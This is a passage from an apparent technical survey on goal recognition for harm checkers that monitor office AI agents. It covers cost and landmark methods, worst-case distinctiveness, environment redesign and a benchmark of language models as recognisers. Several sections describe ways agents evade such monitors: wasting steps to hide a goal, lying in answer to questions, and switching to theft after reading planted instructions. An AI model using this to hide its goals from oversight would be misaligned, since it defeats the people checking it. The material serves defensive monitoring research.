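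Masters and Vered found that papers do not always make clear whether the recogniser updates its priors after each observation or keeps them fixed, and the two can give different answers. On the grid, δ already covers the whole trip from the start, so if the recogniser took the posterior of 0.88 at (1,2) as its new prior and then applied the full cost difference at (2,2), it would count the first rightward move twice and give A a probability of 0.998 instead of 0.98.

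### Counting landmarks

A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a given goal must include. To put block A on block B, for example, a robot arm must at some point hold A while nothing is on B. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks to avoid repeated planner runs. Its recogniser takes the same domain model, initial state and candidate goals as the cost method. It extracts each goal's landmarks once, then scores the goal by the share of them the agent has achieved so far.

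A second version of the score gives more weight to landmarks that fewer goals share. A landmark that belongs to k of the candidate goals has a weight of 1/k. In the office model, suppose the audit's landmarks are E and the comparison with the internal list, while the migration and the theft both have the landmarks E, S and C. All three goals share E, so its weight is ⅓. S and C each belong to two goals, so each has a weight of ½. The comparison belongs only to the audit, so its weight is 1.

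| Observed | Audit, simple share | Migration or theft, simple share | Audit, weighted | Migration or theft, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E, S | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| E, S, C | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

After E, the simple share is highest for the audit only because the audit has fewer landmarks. The weighted score corrects for this, and all three goals tie, as they should, because E fits all of them.

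No plan requires N or D, so they aren't landmarks and don't appear in the table. The score therefore doesn't reflect habits, which in this example are the only part of the agent's behaviour that separates the two goals. It has a similar weakness on the grid. If the recogniser counts only single cells as landmarks, each goal has just two, the start and the goal cell, because those are the only cells every path must visit. At (1,2) the agent has achieved one of the two for both A and B, so the goals tie, whereas the cost method gives A 0.88. Landmarks work well when the world has bottlenecks, which an open grid lacks.

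The scores are also not probabilities, because Pereira and colleagues use no priors. Dividing each weighted score in the last row by the row's total would give theft 44 per cent, however rare thefts are. A harm checker that needs a posterior would have to learn from past runs how often each score occurred with each goal.

In return, the method is fast. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, so programs extract only those they can find quickly, and each update then requires little more than counting the achieved landmarks. Pereira and colleagues also use the count as a filter, discarding goals with few achieved landmarks before a slower recogniser computes probabilities for the rest. A landmark of a harmful goal is also a good step for a harm checker to block, because the agent cannot reach the goal without it. In the office model, C is such a step, and the checker can identify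 it before the agent acts.

Landmarks can also help to estimate costs without a full search. Meneguzzi and colleagues introduce a variable Y_o for the number of times a plan uses action o and have a linear program minimise

Σ_o cost(o) · Y_o

under constraints that every real plan meets. If a plan must contain at least one action from some set, the counts for that set must add up to at least 1. Further constraints make the solution account for the observed actions. The program ignores the order of actions and allows fractional counts, so its answer may not correspond to any plan that an agent could carry out. But Meneguzzi and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the true cost of a plan that fits the observations, and a computer can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for recognition, however. A cost difference subtracts one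 estimate from another, and if both may be too low, the difference can be wrong in either direction.

### What the estimates take for granted

All of these calculations rank the goals on a list or divide probability among them. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that the standard definition of the problem assumes that the true goal is on the list. Suppose that the agent on the grid is really going to (4,0), which is not on the list. When it arrives, it is four moves closer to A than at the start and four moves further from B, so the recogniser gives A a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. No one could detect the error from the probabilities, because a trip to A could well pass through (4,0). Similarly, an office recogniser without theft on its list would give migration an equally high probability during a theft.

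Dividing by the total can hide evidence that the agent's goal is missing from the list. If the agent walks down to (0,−4), it is four moves further from both goals than at the start, but the posteriors are still 0.5 each. A harm checker should therefore keep the raw cost differences along with the posteriors, because a person should review a run that fits every listed goal badly.

The cost and landmark methods also need a complete model of what each action does. For example, the company's export tool might write the customer table to a file and also send a copy to a backup service that a contractor can read. If the domain model lacks that second effect, every recogniser that uses the model treats E as a harmless first step, even though the contractor can already read the data. Pereira relaxes the need for a complete model by marking some requirements and effects as possible rather than known,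 and adapts landmarks to such models. This helps only with effects that an engineer already suspects, such as the tool sending a copy somewhere.

A related assumption is that the agent and the recogniser have the same model of the world. An agent may copy the table to a shared folder in good faith because it wrongly believes the folder is internal. A recogniser whose model correctly marks the folder as external interprets the copy as a migration or a theft. Mistaking the goal may do no harm in this case, since the checker should stop the copy either way.

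The cost method is especially sensitive to how far the agent avoids waste. Masters and Vered note that researchers use "rational" sometimes for an agent that always takes a lowest-cost plan and sometimes for one that merely prefers lower-cost plans. The number β represents how strong that preference is. At (1,2) on the grid, with weights of e^{−βδ}, the same moves give A a probability of 0.73 when β = 0.5, 0.88 when β = 1 and 0.98 when β = 2. A checker that blocks actions above some probability of harm therefore needs a β that fits the agents it watches. It could estimate β from past runs whose goals are known.

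Office agents waste actions when they open the wrong file, repeat a search or try a command that fails. A wasted action that sets the agent back equally for every goal does not change the posterior. One that suits a particular goal counts as evidence for it, so opening an outside folder by mistake slightly raises the probability that the agent's goal is theft. An agent can also waste actions on purpose to mislead the recogniser.

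Finally, recognisers normally assume that the agent has one goal and doesn't change it. PHATT is an exception, since its explanations can contain several plans, but in 2026 Mirsky and colleagues still listed agents with more than one goal among the field's open problems. Changes of goal have received even less attention. According to Masters and Vered, Baker and colleagues began to study them in 2005 and few others followed.

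A harm checker has to handle changes of goal. An office agent may start an honest migration, read a document in which an attacker has planted instructions, and then start stealing. The evidence from the honest steps makes the checker slower to recognise the new goal. If the agent on the grid walks towards A as far as (3,3) and then turns towards B, the recogniser gives A a probability of 0.998 at the turning point, and the agent has to make three moves left before the goals are equally probable. A landmark score responds even more slowly, because the count of achieved landmarks never goes down. One remedy is to restart the calculation whenever the agent reads something from an untrusted source, but this discards evidence that may still be good.

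### Recognisers that learn from data

Learned recognisers do not use a hand-written model. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* divides them into two groups. Some learn an approximate model from data and then reason with it much as described above, while others map observations directly to goals.

GRNet, by Chiari and colleagues (2023), is a neural network that infers goals directly from observed actions, after training on action sequences from one domain. It predicts whether each fact in the domain will be true at the end, then scores each candidate goal by how many of the goal's facts it predicts. Someone still has to add new goals to the list of candidates. But because the network predicts facts rather than particular goals, a company could add a goal without retraining, as long as the goal consists of facts the network was trained to predict.

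A 2022 method by Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi uses reinforcement learning. For each goal g, a program practises in a simulator and learns a number Q_g(s, a), which estimates how much future reward an agent pursuing g can expect after taking action a in state s. The recogniser then adds these numbers up along the observed run,

Σ_i Q_g(s_i, a_i),

and picks the goal with the highest total. It never needs a description of what the actions do, but the simulator has to behave like the real office. Training is the expensive part, with a separate round for each goal, while an update during a run takes one lookup per goal. Polyvyanyy and colleagues (2020) instead reconstruct a plan library from logs of past runs and measure how closely the observed actions follow the typical course for each goal. This saves the labour of writing recipes, though a plan that appears in no log remains unknown.

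Learning has an advantage in the office because a learned recogniser can pick up habits. If the logs show that thieves tend to delete the export record, the recogniser can use that even though no plan requires the deletion. In their survey, Amado and colleagues describe a comparison by Borrajo and colleagues, partly on financial tasks, that is consistent with this. Learned recognisers did better where particular actions went with particular goals, while model-based ones did better where plans only partly fixed the order of actions. Learned recognisers are also faster, but in a study by Maynard and colleagues, also covered in the survey, neural networks matched the accuracy of Ramírez and Geffner's method only in a few domains and only with a very large training set.

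A harm checker has little training data for the goals it most needs to recognise. A company may have logs of thousands of migrations but hardly any of thefts. Amado and colleagues find that recognisers trained on past runs usually assume those runs were optimal or at least rational, and that approximate models offer few guarantees when the data lack examples of some change of state. Harmful plans are likely to involve such rarely seen changes. The company could have people stage thefts to fill the gap, but deep-learning recognisers often generalise poorly beyond their training cases, so one trained on staged thefts may miss thefts carried out differently.

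## How ambiguous the first steps of a plan are

A recogniser can usually infer little from the first actions of a harmful plan. Plans for different goals often begin with the same actions, and an action that fits two goals equally well doesn't change their relative probability. Harmful goals are also rare, so one may remain improbable even after an action that favours it.

### The probability of theft, step by step

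Suppose that 70 per cent of the office agent's runs are audits, 29.9 per cent are migrations and 0.1 per cent are thefts. The numbers are invented, and theft is rarer than in the earlier examples. To keep the arithmetic simple, every run now begins with the export, E.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow here in the form of odds. After the actions a₁, …, aₜ, the odds of theft against migration are

P(theft | Ω) / P(migration | Ω) = [P(theft) / P(migration)] × Π_i [P(a_i | theft, a₁…a_{i−1}) / P(a_i | migration, a₁…a_{i−1})].

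The odds of theft start at 1 to 299. Each action multiplies them by a factor, which is the rate at which thieves take that action at that point divided by the rate at which migrators do. Both always do E, S and C, so the factor for each of these is 1. Suppose the agent then deletes the export record (D) in 5 per cent of migrations and 90 per cent of thefts. The factor for D is 0.90/0.05 = 18.

| Observed so far | Audit | Migration | Theft |
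|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| E | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| E, S | 0 | 99.67% | 0.33% |
| E, S, C | 0 | 99.67% | 0.33% |
| E, S, C, D | 0 | 94.3% | 5.7% |

Opening the outside folder more than triples the probability of theft, but only because it rules out an audit as the goal. The probability of migration rises in the same proportion. As in the earlier PHATT example, C changes neither probability, and D comes only after the data have left.

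With the losses used earlier (100 units for a completed theft and 1 for a blocked migration), blocking has the lower expected loss once the probability of theft passes 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. A checker that followed this rule would allow C, when the probability is 0.33 per cent. The probability passes the threshold one action too late, when it reaches 5.7 per cent.

To make theft as likely as migration, the recogniser would need to observe something 299 times as common among thieves as among migrators. Even if every thief deleted the record and only 1 migrator in 100 did, the probability of theft after D would be only 25 per cent.

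### Worst-case distinctiveness

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, introduced a measure of how long this ambiguity can last. They call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it begins an optimal plan, meaning one of lowest cost, for at least two of the candidate goals. Worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) is the length of the longest such sequence:

WCD = max { |π| : π begins an optimal plan for g′ and an optimal plan for g″, where g′ ≠ g″ }.

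One measure of how ambiguous a plan's first steps are is the largest number of steps an agent can take before its actions rule out all goals but one. A company can calculate this number before any agent starts work, because it depends on the environment and the list of goals, not on a particular run.

On the grid from the previous section, the agent starts at (0,0) and is going to either A at (4,4) or B at (−4,4). Every shortest route to A has four moves up and four right, in some order, and every shortest route to B has four up and four left. An agent that makes all its upward moves first is still on a shortest route to both goals when it reaches (0,4), and its next move has to reveal its goal. The grid's WCD is therefore 4. Many agents will reveal their goal earlier, since one that starts by moving right can only be going to A.

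Keren and colleagues assume that agents act optimally, that each action has a predictable outcome and that the observer sees everything. They prove that once the observer has seen more steps than the WCD, at most one goal remains possible. The ambiguity can't return, because further steps can't make a goal possible again once it has been ruled out. They also show that the WCD can't exceed the number of steps in an optimal plan for the goal that takes the second-most steps to reach, because two goals can share at most the whole of the shorter plan. On the grid that limit is 8, twice the actual WCD.

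In the office example, E, S, C is the optimal plan for both a migration and a theft. The two goals share all three steps, so the WCD is 3, the maximum possible here. The notice and the deletion are habits that neither goal requires.

For a harm checker, the number of shared steps matters less than whether a distinguishing step appears before the irreversible step takes effect. Suppose step h of a harmful plan is irreversible, and the plan shares at most its first w steps with any harmless plan. A checker that sees each action before it takes effect can be sure of recognising the goal in time only if w < h. A plan with twenty shared steps, a distinguishing twenty-first and a harmful twenty-second meets this condition. The office theft shares only three steps with a harmless plan but fails the condition, because the third step is already irreversible (w = h = 3).

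The WCD also implicitly treats all goals as equally likely, as Keren, Gal and Karpas point out in a later survey, also titled *Goal Recognition Design*. They describe an alternative by Wayllace and colleagues (2017), expected-case distinctiveness, which averages over goals weighted by their prior probabilities. This average can be misleading for rare harms. In the office, an audit shares one step with the other plans, and the migration and the theft share three with each other, so the weighted average is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 3 = 1.6 steps. Thefts contribute only 0.003 of that, so making them much easier or harder to recognise would hardly change the average. The worst case over pairs of one harmful and one harmless goal is more useful here.

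Calculating the WCD by listing every optimal plan soon becomes impractical, since even the small grid has 70 shortest routes to each goal. The faster of the two methods that Keren and colleagues propose, latest-split, turns each pair of goals into one ordinary planning problem. Two imaginary agents, one for each goal, start together and may separate once. An action they take together costs 2 − ε instead of 2, so the planner keeps them together for as long as possible. If ε is less than 1 divided by the upper limit on the WCD (1/8 on the grid), the total reduction is always too small to justify a detour. The optimal solution on the grid moves both agents up four cells together and then each one sideways, for a total cost of 4(2 − ε) + 8 = 16 − 4ε. The number of joint actions is the WCD for that pair, and the highest value over all pairs is the WCD of the whole environment.

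### Changing the environment so that goals show sooner

If an environment allows long ambiguous sequences, its owner may be able to change it to shorten them. Keren and colleagues call this goal recognition design. Their example is an airport hall where passengers for domestic and international flights can walk the same way for most of its length. A barrier just inside the entrance makes them turn towards their gates immediately.

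On the grid, blocking the cell (0,1) forces an agent that doesn't want to waste moves to go left or right first, so its first move reveals its goal and the WCD falls from 4 to 0. Both goals are still eight moves away, so honest agents don't need longer routes. In the 2014 version, the designer may only remove actions, and only if no goal takes more actions to reach. Among the changes that achieve the lowest WCD, the best one removes the fewest actions.

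*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) adds a gentler kind of change, action conditioning, which makes one action possible only after another. Suppose an agent must collect a key at (4,0) before it can enter A. The shortest route to A now goes right four times and then up four times, which is still eight moves. An agent going to B starts by moving up or left, so the first move again reveals the goal, even though no cell is blocked.

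The office equivalent is to move the notice to the account owner, N, ahead of the copy, C. Suppose first that the company only asks for this order, and that 95 per cent of migrations follow it but only 10 per cent of thefts do. If an agent proposes C without having sent a notice, the odds of theft rise by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18, and the probability of theft is 5.7 per cent. The earlier calculation gave the same figure after D, but here the checker can still refuse the copy. An honest migrator who would have sent the notice anyway does no extra work.

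The company could also enforce the order, so that C is impossible without N. This stops every thief who won't notify the account owner. But a thief who sends the notice takes the same four steps as a migrator (E, S, N and C), so the WCD rises from 3 to 4. The rule may still work if the company holds the copy until the account owner has had time to object. The protection then comes from a person who knows about the migration, and the rule doesn't help a recogniser that sees only the actions. Keren and colleagues warn of a similar effect on the grid, where forcing every agent through the same cell raises both the cost of the routes and the WCD. They prove that conditions on actions can't add ambiguous sequences as long as they don't raise the minimum cost of reaching the goals. Enforcing the notice does raise that cost, because the shortest plan for either goal grows from three actions to four.

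A more basic reason the grid is easier to improve than the office is that its goals lie in different places. Some shortest routes therefore already separate at the first move, and the barrier removes the rest. The migration and the theft have the same optimal plan, so removing an action from one removes it from the other, and no set of removals can separate them. The company has to create a difference, for instance by disabling C and providing an upload tool that reaches only suppliers under contract. Thieves would have no use for the tool, so using it would indicate a migration. The standard definition of the problem rules out this change because it requires every goal on the list to remain reachable. That requirement protects airport passengers, but a company has no reason to keep theft possible.

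A designer who wants to reveal the agent's plan as well as its goal must usually make more changes to the environment. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) uses a slightly smaller grid whose WCD is also 4. Removing one move lets an observer recognise the goal from the first action. To reveal the whole plan that early, the designer must remove three moves, leaving only one optimal route to each goal.

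### What redesign has achieved in tests

Choosing what to change takes a lot of computation because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The pruned-reduce algorithm of Keren and colleagues avoids checking most of them. It finds the two plans that share the longest ambiguous sequence and considers removing only actions that appear in those plans, since removing anything else would leave that sequence intact. After each removal, it recalculates the WCD and repeats the search. It also abandons any combination that raises the cost of reaching a goal, because further removals can't lower that cost.

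They tested it on four standard planning domains with a limit of 30 minutes per problem:

| Domain | Completed by exhaustive search | Completed by pruned-reduce | Problems in which pruned-reduce lowered the WCD | Average reduction, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 9% | 95% | 21% | 3.45 |
| A second grid domain | 44% | 85% | 47% | 3.36 |
| Logistics | 22% | 86% | 14% | 3.46 |
| Stacking blocks | 11% | 63% | 9% | 1 |

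When a reduction was possible, it was often large and needed few changes. In one problem from the second grid domain, forbidding a single move cut the WCD from 4 to 0. But in most problems, the algorithm found no way to reduce the WCD without making some goal harder to reach. Most of those searches finished, but some ran out of time.

The 2019 experiments used more domains and allowed up to four changes per problem. The domain closest to harm checking was a model of computer intrusion. When the observer could see every action and the agents were optimal, the average WCD was only 1.1, and removing or reordering actions didn't lower it in any problem. When the observer couldn't see some of the actions, the average WCD was 3.5, and making up to four hidden actions visible lowered it in 71 per cent of the problems, by an average of 1.73 steps. A company whose harm checker misses part of what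 an agent does may therefore gain more from better logging than from new restrictions.

The grid illustrates why. Suppose the observer can't see the agent's first move to the right or left. The barrier at (0,1) still forces the agent to choose a side immediately, but the observer doesn't learn which side until the second move. Keren and colleagues give a similar example and solve it with one sensor beside the entrance.

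Most later work extends goal recognition design to new settings, such as wasteful agents, unreliable actions or observers that miss some of what happens. A few papers mainly make the search faster. Son and colleagues (2016) describe the whole problem as a set of logical rules and use a general solver. Keren and colleagues report in their survey that this method outperformed the planning-based methods for optimal agents under full observation. Pozanco and colleagues first generate a set of good plans and then consider only the actions in them. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster than the 2014 approach.

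### Agents that waste steps

A barrier that lowers the WCD for optimal agents can have no effect on it when agents are allowed a few extra moves. Suppose an agent on the grid may take up to ten moves to reach a goal eight moves away. It can go right once, up twice, left once and up twice more, which brings it to (0,4) after six moves. It can still reach either goal in the remaining four, so the WCD is 6. This route never touches (0,1), so blocking that cell leaves the WCD at 6. Keren and colleagues find the same value on their smaller grid and report that three barriers reduce it to 0. That result presumably excludes agents that retrace their steps, because no barrier stops an agent from stepping left, stepping back and then going right.

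In their intrusion problems, the average WCD under full observation rose from 1.1 for optimal agents to 2.7 with one spare action, 3.8 with two and 4.9 with three. Agents may waste these actions through carelessness or use them to hide their goal, and the calculation covers both because it assumes the worst case. An intrusion can therefore stay ambiguous to a harm checker for about five actions if the intruder has three to spare, compared with about one if the intruder is efficient.

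Unreliable actions have a similar effect. The survey describes an agent whose moves succeed 80 per cent of the time and otherwise end in a neighbouring cell. Even with the barrier in place, an observer who sees a first step to the right can no longer be sure that the agent is going to the goal on the right, because it may have slipped. Wayllace and colleagues therefore measure ambiguity by the expected cost an agent can incur before its goal becomes clear, instead of by the number of ambiguous steps.

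In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that wasted steps stay within a fixed limit. They instead use a model of how the agents actually behave, which can be a neural network trained on past behaviour. A separate neural network, trained on simulated environments, predicts the WCD of a layout. The method then changes the layout one piece at a time, each time choosing the change with the largest predicted reduction in WCD after allowing for its cost. On 13-by-13 grids, exhaustive search and pruned-reduce couldn't finish a single environment within an hour, while the new method remained practical and found larger reductions than simpler step-by-step searches.

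They also tested the idea on people. In the first experiment, 200 paid participants steered through small grids towards assigned goals. A model that assumed people always take a shortest route predicted 71 per cent of the moves of participants held back for testing, and a model trained on the other participants' moves predicted 84 per cent. In the second experiment, another 200 participants navigated either the original grids or grids that one of three methods had redesigned. On the grids redesigned with the trained model, participants with different goals shared fewer moves, and a Bayesian recogniser inferred their goals more accurately from the first part of each route. The participants had no reason to hide their goals, so the experiment is good evidence about careless agents but gives no evidence about agents who do hide them, such as thieves.

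### Drawing out the difference during a run

Barriers and required steps are set up before the agent starts, but an observer can also act while the agent is working. The survey describes a 2018 method by Mirsky and colleagues that lets the observer ask the agent questions. It chooses each question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty, given the current probabilities of the goals. In the office, a question that distinguishes audits from all other goals helps after E but not after S. When the agent proposes C, the useful question is which supplier the folder belongs to, and the company has to be able to check the answer because a thief can lie.

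In Shvo and McIlraith's 2020 method, the observer looks for landmarks that belong to as few goals as possible and rules out the goals that don't fit what it finds. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) credits them with the first formal definition of the problem and proposes a probabilistic version in which the observer must act to gather evidence. Such methods can't distinguish the migration from the theft if the model gives both the same landmarks. The observer would need another fact to look up, such as whether the folder's owner has a contract with the company.

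Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, reward agents for actions that agents of different types value differently. One of their motivating cases is an organisation that wants to distinguish its employees from intruders. If an agent of type i normally receives the reward R_i(s, a) for action a in state s, the organisation adds a payment x(s, a) ≥ 0, so that the agent acts on

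R_i(s, a) + x(s, a).

Every agent gets the same offer, so the organisation doesn't need to know their types in advance. It chooses the payments to minimise the remaining uncertainty about an agent's type, after allowing for their cost. In simulated grids, the observer inferred types more accurately and efficiently with the incentives than without them.

A sales office might offer same-day approval to any agent that names a contracted supplier before it exports the table. An honest migrator would normally accept because faster approval saves time, and a thief has no supplier to name. An agent that declines the offer therefore stands out before it takes the first of the three shared steps. But the method depends on knowing what each type of agent wants, and Wei and colleagues assume that every type responds to incentives in its own interest. An honest agent that follows an old script and ignores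 the offer would look like a thief.

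## How accuracy grows with the number of observed steps

If a company can't change the environment to reveal goals sooner, its recogniser has to wait for more actions. Researchers measure how much waiting helps by choosing a goal, showing a recogniser part of a plan for it, and comparing the recogniser's answer with the chosen goal. Accuracy usually rises as they show more of the plan. But in the most common tests, the part shown includes late actions as well as early ones, and a harm checker has to decide before the late actions happen.

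### The standard test

Pereira and colleagues illustrate the task with Blocks World, a domain in which a robot arm rearranges lettered blocks. The candidate goals are stacks that spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. The agent is building RED, and its plan has six actions:

1. Take D off B.
2. Put D on the table.
3. Take E off A.
4. Put E on D.
5. Pick up R.
6. Put R on E.

A recogniser that observes all six actions can easily infer RED. Pereira and colleagues point out that the answer is no longer trivial if the last action is missing.

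Researchers turn plans like this into test problems by deleting actions at random. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a collection by Pereira and Meneguzzi that covers 15 domains. At the 10 per cent level, each action in the full plan has a 10 per cent chance of being kept, and the remaining actions stay in order. The other levels are 30, 50, 70 and 100 per cent, and at 100 per cent the recogniser gets the whole plan. It also gets the domain model, the initial state and the list of candidate goals.

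The recogniser returns the goal it considers most likely, or several goals if they tie. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the returned set includes the true goal. Spread is the average number of goals in the set. Precision combines the two:

precision = (1/N) Σ_i 1[g_i ∈ R_i] / |R_i|,

where N is the number of problems, g_i the true goal of problem i and R_i the set the recogniser returns for it. The term 1[g_i ∈ R_i] is 1 if the set includes the true goal and 0 otherwise. A set of four goals that includes the true one therefore counts as 1 towards accuracy but only ¼ towards precision.

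Accuracy can mislead because a recogniser that always returns every goal is 100 per cent accurate. When Gusmão and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B Blocks World problems with only 10 per cent of the actions shown, its accuracy was 63.1 per cent, but it returned an average of 6.6 goals out of about 20. A random set of that size would include the true goal about 33 per cent of the time, so the model did better than chance.

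Precision can also mislead when one goal is rare. In the last version of the office example, 99.67 per cent of the runs that reached C were migrations. A recogniser that always answered "migration" would have an accuracy and a precision of 99.67 per cent and a spread of 1, but would miss every theft. Anyone choosing a recogniser for a harm checker therefore needs separate figures for harmful and harmless goals, which an average over all problems doesn't provide.

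### Language models as recognisers

Gusmão and colleagues used the standard test to see whether language models can recognise goals without training or worked examples for the task. The prompt contained everything a conventional recogniser would get. They asked the model to score each goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for the highest score and explain its reasoning.

They tested four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, and Qwen 3.5-9B from Alibaba. For comparison, they ran the landmark-counting method of Pereira and colleagues on the same problems. These came from four domains:

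| Domain | Average number of candidate goals | Average length of the full plan, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 20.3 | 14.5 |
| Campus (a simple domain with short plans) | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Driverlog (drivers and trucks delivering packages) | 7.1 | 21.7 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 7.3 | 51.9 |

There were 163 problems at the 100 per cent level and 429 at each of the others. Accuracy over all four domains was as follows:

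| Actions shown | Landmark counting | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B seems to do much better than landmark counting when few actions are available. Spread and precision show that it got there by returning more goals:

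| Measure | Actions shown | Landmark counting | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 10% | 1.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Spread | 50% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Spread | 100% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Precision | 10% | 39.4% | 27.6% | 14.9% | 16.4% |
| Precision | 50% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 22.6% |
| Precision | 100% | 89.1% | 94.2% | 66.3% | 32.1% |

Landmark counting is more precise than GPT-OSS-20B at every level of observation except 100 per cent, where GPT-OSS-20B overtakes it. The better method for partial plans depends on the use. The longer list might suit a checker that sends suspicious runs to a person, because it omits the true goal less often. A list of five goals is less useful to a checker that has to block or allow an action by itself if some of those goals are harmless.

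The accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o fell as the share of steps observed rose from 10 to 30 per cent, even though the models had more evidence. GPT-5.4's spread, the average number of goals it listed, fell from 4.6 to 2.0, while its precision rose from 14.9 to 22.4 per cent. Its list shrank faster than its selection of goals improved, so it left out the true goal more often.

GPT-4o's results in individual domains are weaker than its accuracy suggests. On Campus it was 100 per cent accurate at every level of observation, and Gusmão and colleagues infer that general knowledge is enough when there are only two goals and the vocabulary is familiar. But with 10 per cent of the steps observed, it returned an average of 1.9 of the two goals, and its precision of 53 per cent was little better than tossing a coin. In the Dock-Worker Robots domain, when given the complete plan, it returned an average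 of 1.9 of 7.3 goals and was accurate in 25 per cent of problems, about as often as if it had picked that many goals at random.

### Why some models gain so little from more actions

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how well they combine a growing series of observations into one judgement. They argue that GPT-4o knows the domains well enough to match landmark counting with 10 per cent of the steps observed, but then fails to use further evidence. The written explanations give this some support. GPT-4o often mentioned a relevant block and then gave scores that ignored it, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing actions, but in one problem it worked out an incorrect ten-block stack despite having every action. GPT-OSS-20B usually worked out what the observed actions would make true and compared the result with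 each goal. This works well for a complete plan, but when actions were missing, the model sometimes mistook an intermediate state for the final one. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned nothing.

This evidence about reasoning is limited because the prompt required the scores before the explanation. Gusmão and colleagues chose that order so that the explanation couldn't bias the scores, but this also kept it from improving them. The explanation may not describe how the model reached its scores. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether additional actions would help GPT-4o more if it wrote the explanation first.

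GPT-OSS-20B's lead over GPT-5.4 may come from longer reasoning rather than a better ability to combine evidence. GPT-OSS-20B produced an average of about 6,800 to 11,200 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, depending on the level, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. All the models had to fill in the same answer form, so most of GPT-OSS-20B's text was probably reasoning that came before its answer. But longer output doesn't guarantee better results, since Qwen 3.5-9B produced even more text and did worst.

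The prompt also didn't tell the models that actions could be missing. Gaps can make a sequence look impossible, for example when the arm puts down a block that it never picked up. Qwen 3.5-9B sometimes declared such sequences impossible and stopped, and in one problem GPT-OSS-20B responded by giving every goal the same score. A complete prefix has no such gaps, so a harm checker that observes one might get better results from these models than their scores at the lower levels suggest.

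The study has other gaps. The domains are well known, and Gusmão and colleagues didn't rename the objects and actions to check whether the models relied on familiar words. They also didn't include false observations. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's frontier model when they ran the tests, and the results don't show how later models would perform.

Speed also matters when a checker holds each action until it has decided. Landmark counting took 2.5 to 3.5 seconds per problem on average, and GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds. GPT-OSS-20B, the most accurate of the models, took 98 to 134 seconds on the researchers' own hardware, though it would take less time on a faster machine.

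### A random subset and a prefix

All these figures have a limitation that matters especially for harm checking. A test at the 10 per cent level uses a random 10 per cent of the plan's actions rather than the first 10 per cent. The sample can therefore include the last action, while a harm checker has only the actions taken so far.

In the RED example, the first three actions are a sensible start for all three words, because each word has D at the bottom and taking E off A frees both blocks. A recogniser that observes only the first half of the plan therefore can't distinguish the goals. If a test instead keeps each action with a probability of 50 per cent, the recogniser observes at least one of the last three actions in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent of problems. In half the problems it observes the last action, which reveals the goal by putting R on E.

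Longer plans make the problem worse. In the Dock-Worker Robots domain, the recogniser gets five or six of about 52 actions at the 10 per cent level. If it gets five, the last will on average be about the 44th action of the plan. Accuracy at this level is therefore measured with very little evidence, but often with some from near the end of the plan. In the office example, a test that kept half the actions of a theft would show the recogniser the deletion of the export record in half the problems where it happened, although the deletion comes after the data have left.

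Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, compared recognition from the first part of a run with recognition from a random subset of its steps. They built a public test suite for recognisers trained by reinforcement learning, with tasks such as parking a car, moving a ball through a maze and reaching for a point with a robot arm. Each problem had three to nine candidate goals, and the recogniser observed 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of the run.

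GC-GRAML is a recogniser that compares the observed run with example runs for each goal. On the parking task, it was right 54 per cent of the time when it observed the first 30 per cent of a run and 88 per cent of the time when it observed a random 30 per cent. With the robot arm, the difference was small. Five recognisers scored between 79 and 90 per cent on 30 per cent prefixes and between 84 and 88 per cent on random subsets of the same size. This is probably because an arm reaching for a point moves towards it from the start, so its early movements already indicate the goal. How far a published figure based on random subsets overstates accuracy on prefixes therefore depends on how long plans for different goals stay alike.

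The mazes show how accuracy grows when a recogniser sees only prefixes:

| Share of the run observed, from the start | Maze with four rooms: DRACO | Maze with four rooms: BG-GRAML | Maze with a central obstacle: DRACO | Maze with a central obstacle: BG-GRAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 75% | 57% | 40% |
| 50% | 79% | 80% | 81% | 42% |
| 70% | 78% | 91% | 92% | 70% |
| 100% | 87% | 96% | 87% | 80% |

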